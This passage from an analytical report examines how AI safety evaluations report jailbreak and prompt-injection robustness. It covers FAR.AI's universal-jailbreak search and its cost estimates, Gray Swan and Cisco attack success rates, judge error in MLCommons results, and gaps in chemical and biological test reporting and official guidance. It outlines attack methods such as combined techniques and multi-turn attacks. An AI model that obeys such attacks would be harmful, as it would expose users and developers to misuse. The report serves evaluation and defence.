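Sexual content has the smallest gap of any hazard but also the lowest safe rate, before and after the attacks. A buyer who looked only at gaps would mistake the weakest category for the most robust.

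The safe rate under attack is a mean over tactics, not a minimum. If a system always withstood nine tactics and always failed against a tenth, its safe rate would be 90%, although an attacker who knew the tenth tactic would always succeed. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak tactics dilute the effect of strong ones. Their two most effective tactics did a lot of damage overall, and the least effective did almost none.

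They also concede that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and say the grades are not an assessment of risk. But MLCommons has recorded the result of every tactic on every prompt, so it could calculate two worst-case scores without further tests. One is a worst-configuration score, the safe rate under the most damaging tactic, and the other is an item-level score, the share of prompts on which a system withstood every tactic.

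The size of the gap is uncertain because the judge makes errors. On a set of 921 items altered with the same tactics, it passed 17.1% of violating replies and wrongly failed 29.7% of safe ones. With those error rates, a system that never gave a violating reply would have a measured safe rate of only about 70%. The 39 systems averaged almost 80% on ordinary prompts, so the judge must have failed a smaller share of safe replies there. If the error rates for altered prompts hold for the full test, correcting for them turns the measured 60% into a true safe rate of about 81%. Much of the 20-point gap could then come from the judge wrongly failing more safe replies when prompts are altered. The 81% isn't a reliable estimate either, because the 921 items may not resemble the replies in the full test, but it shows that the judge's errors can shift the score by as much as the gap.

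Goel and colleagues consider this judge too inaccurate for a finished benchmark but use it because its results are stable. Stable errors distort a ranking of systems less than they distort the size of a gap, but this draft has no public ranking because MLCommons removed the systems' names. Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but MLCommons still listed the benchmark as a draft in June 2026.

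### Attack success and the attacker's budget

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. In July 2026, the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI published results for four leading models and stated the number of attempts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the nonprofit compiled more than 60 publicly documented techniques, wrote software to combine them, and tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

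The 1,000 random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts are enough to calculate the chance that an attacker drawing at random from the same set finds at least one universal jailbreak.

| Random attacks tried | Chance of success, Grok 4.5 | Chance of success, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 48% | 17% |
| 50 | 96% | 61% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 85% |

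With one attempt, both models look fairly safe. With 100, an attacker with no particular skill would probably break either of them.

Skill had a larger effect than persistence. Of the 500 expert-guided attacks, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6% and 2% of the random attacks. The totals across both sets were 448 and 249. FAR.AI compiled the techniques before combining them, and the combinations in the random set were drawn by chance, so nobody could choose those attacks to be harder or easier on a particular model. The expert-guided set is better understood as a search of stated size than as a fixed test, because the experts influenced which attacks it included.

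FAR.AI also converts the budget into money, estimating that finding a universal jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own account, adds that breaking Grok's weakest domain cost only $24, a worst-group figure. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,000.

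That result is strong evidence of a difference between the models, but it has two limits. By the usual calculation for a test with no failures, up to 0.3% of random attacks of this kind could still work on the two stronger models. The definition also excludes an attack that succeeds on 70% of the requests in a domain. Like a worst-configuration score, the search looks for one attack that breaks nearly everything, but an attacker who needs only one answer can use a less general one.

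Other published figures use different budgets. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a safeguard. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in model reports from November 2026. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, at least one would succeed 19% of the time in 15 attempts and 76% of the time in 100. If the 1.4% instead came from a few requests that always get through while the rest never do, more attempts would not raise the success rate. The one-attempt figure fits both cases, so it can't replace a test with a larger budget.

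For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, the same tracker allows 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. These rates aren't comparable with the one-attempt figures because both the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

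Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It collects attacks through public competitions, and those that worked on the models in a competition may work less well on later models. A low attack success rate on a new model could therefore partly reflect the age of the attacks.

An attacker's budget can also include the number of turns in a conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-prompt attacks with multi-turn attacks on 15 models. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Allowing more turns can't make the attacker less successful if every single-prompt attack is still available, so Nova Lite's result shows that Cisco's multi-turn test was separate from the single-prompt test rather than an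 extension of it. A worst-case score covering both tests should be at least the higher of each model's two success rates.

Developers' summaries can be less specific. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. This comparison helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but those deciding whether to let an agent read untrusted email need the attack success rate and the number of attempts.

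Success rates also count minor and severe jailbreaks equally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating individual jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four points: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easy it is to find, and how easy it is to use. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The Forum advises against relying on the scale while it collects comments. If it adopts a final version, evaluators could report the most severe jailbreak found within the budget alongside the success rate.

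### What reports on chemical and biological tests leave out

Readers can't judge whether a highest score reflects a serious effort unless the developer describes that effort. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for the elicitation techniques, the safeguards active during the test, the mean and maximum scores, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions. These would supply most of what a worst-case report needs, although STREAM doesn't call for a gap.

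Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with three reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met for at least one test in one of the reports, and another eight were met in part.

No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues discuss three of them:

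- An example question with an answer. Claude Opus 4's report used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and without an example readers can't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning.
- Full details of elicitation. Without them, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator didn't try hard enough.
- Falsification conditions, meaning the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. These correspond to the decision rule in a worst-case declaration.

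A model's score can depend on the answer format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers required the model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format produced higher scores but did not show o3's advantage. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities therefore needs the results for each format, not only the maximum.

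The comparison has limits. All three reports came out before STREAM. The three analysts had helped write the standard and relied on their own judgement for borderline cases, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report was probably worse.

Reports from 2026 suggest progress on some points. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic explains its rating. It treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that ruled out the higher rating for Claude Mythos 5.1.

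Developers are still criticized for not stating falsification conditions, the results that would change their conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model. No team working with that model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility in a biological exercise. He agreed with Anthropic's decision to keep the lower rating but asked what score would have changed it. This is one commentator's reading of one report, not a new audit against STREAM. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of published results lack at least one basic setting, which suggests that elicitation details are still scarce too, though the finding covers benchmarks of every kind.

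### What official guidance asks for

NIST, the US standards institute, opened its draft NIST AI 800-2 for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and is separate from the statistical report NIST AI 800-3. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft is intended for voluntary adoption.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's passages relevant to worst cases. The draft discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that prompt format and task conditions can cause variation that a statistical analysis doesn't capture. It lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice and notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The team behind the Princeton reliability study wrote the comment, and they want NIST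 to also recommend publishing worst outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed advice on elicitation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The Network is a group of government bodies whose members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its document still links to the draft version of NIST AI 800-2.

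The Network advises evaluators to divide a test into three parts: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for improving the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should record every setting they tried and rejected, and state the reasoning effort, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on.

Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh items removes the luck involved in picking the highest or lowest of many scores, but it leaves fewer items for the final test. With a 500-item benchmark, the final score would be based on 100 to 150 items. At 100 items, an 80% score has a standard error of four percentage points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, so an evaluator with a small benchmark could tune on fewer items.

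The Network recommends choosing a statistic that suits the purpose, such as "mean accuracy for typical-case performance, or worst-case statistics for risk assessment". It does not define a worst-case statistic or the test space over which to compute it. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so it gives no guidance on attack budgets or on how large a gap is acceptable.

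The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories commit to its terms. As the Network notes, an appendix to the Code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result isn't caused by a flaw in the test, and external validity means it holds outside the test conditions. The same appendix calls for signatories to put at least as much effort into elicitation as realistic misusers would.

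| Document | Legal status | Most relevant provision | Worst-case figure or gap required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, in draft | Worst-case measurement listed as an emerging practice | No |
| The Network's advice | Voluntary | Worst-case statistics suggested for risk assessment | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Validity, reproducibility and realistic elicitation effort | No |
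| EU AI Act | Binding | State-of-the-art evaluation and documented adversarial testing | No |

The Code's requirement of external validity comes closest to requiring a worst-case score. A developer who claims that a safeguard will hold in ordinary use has to support the claim, and the minimum score over declared conditions is one form of evidence. An average over many attacks might also be accepted, because the requirement doesn't specify which statistic to use.
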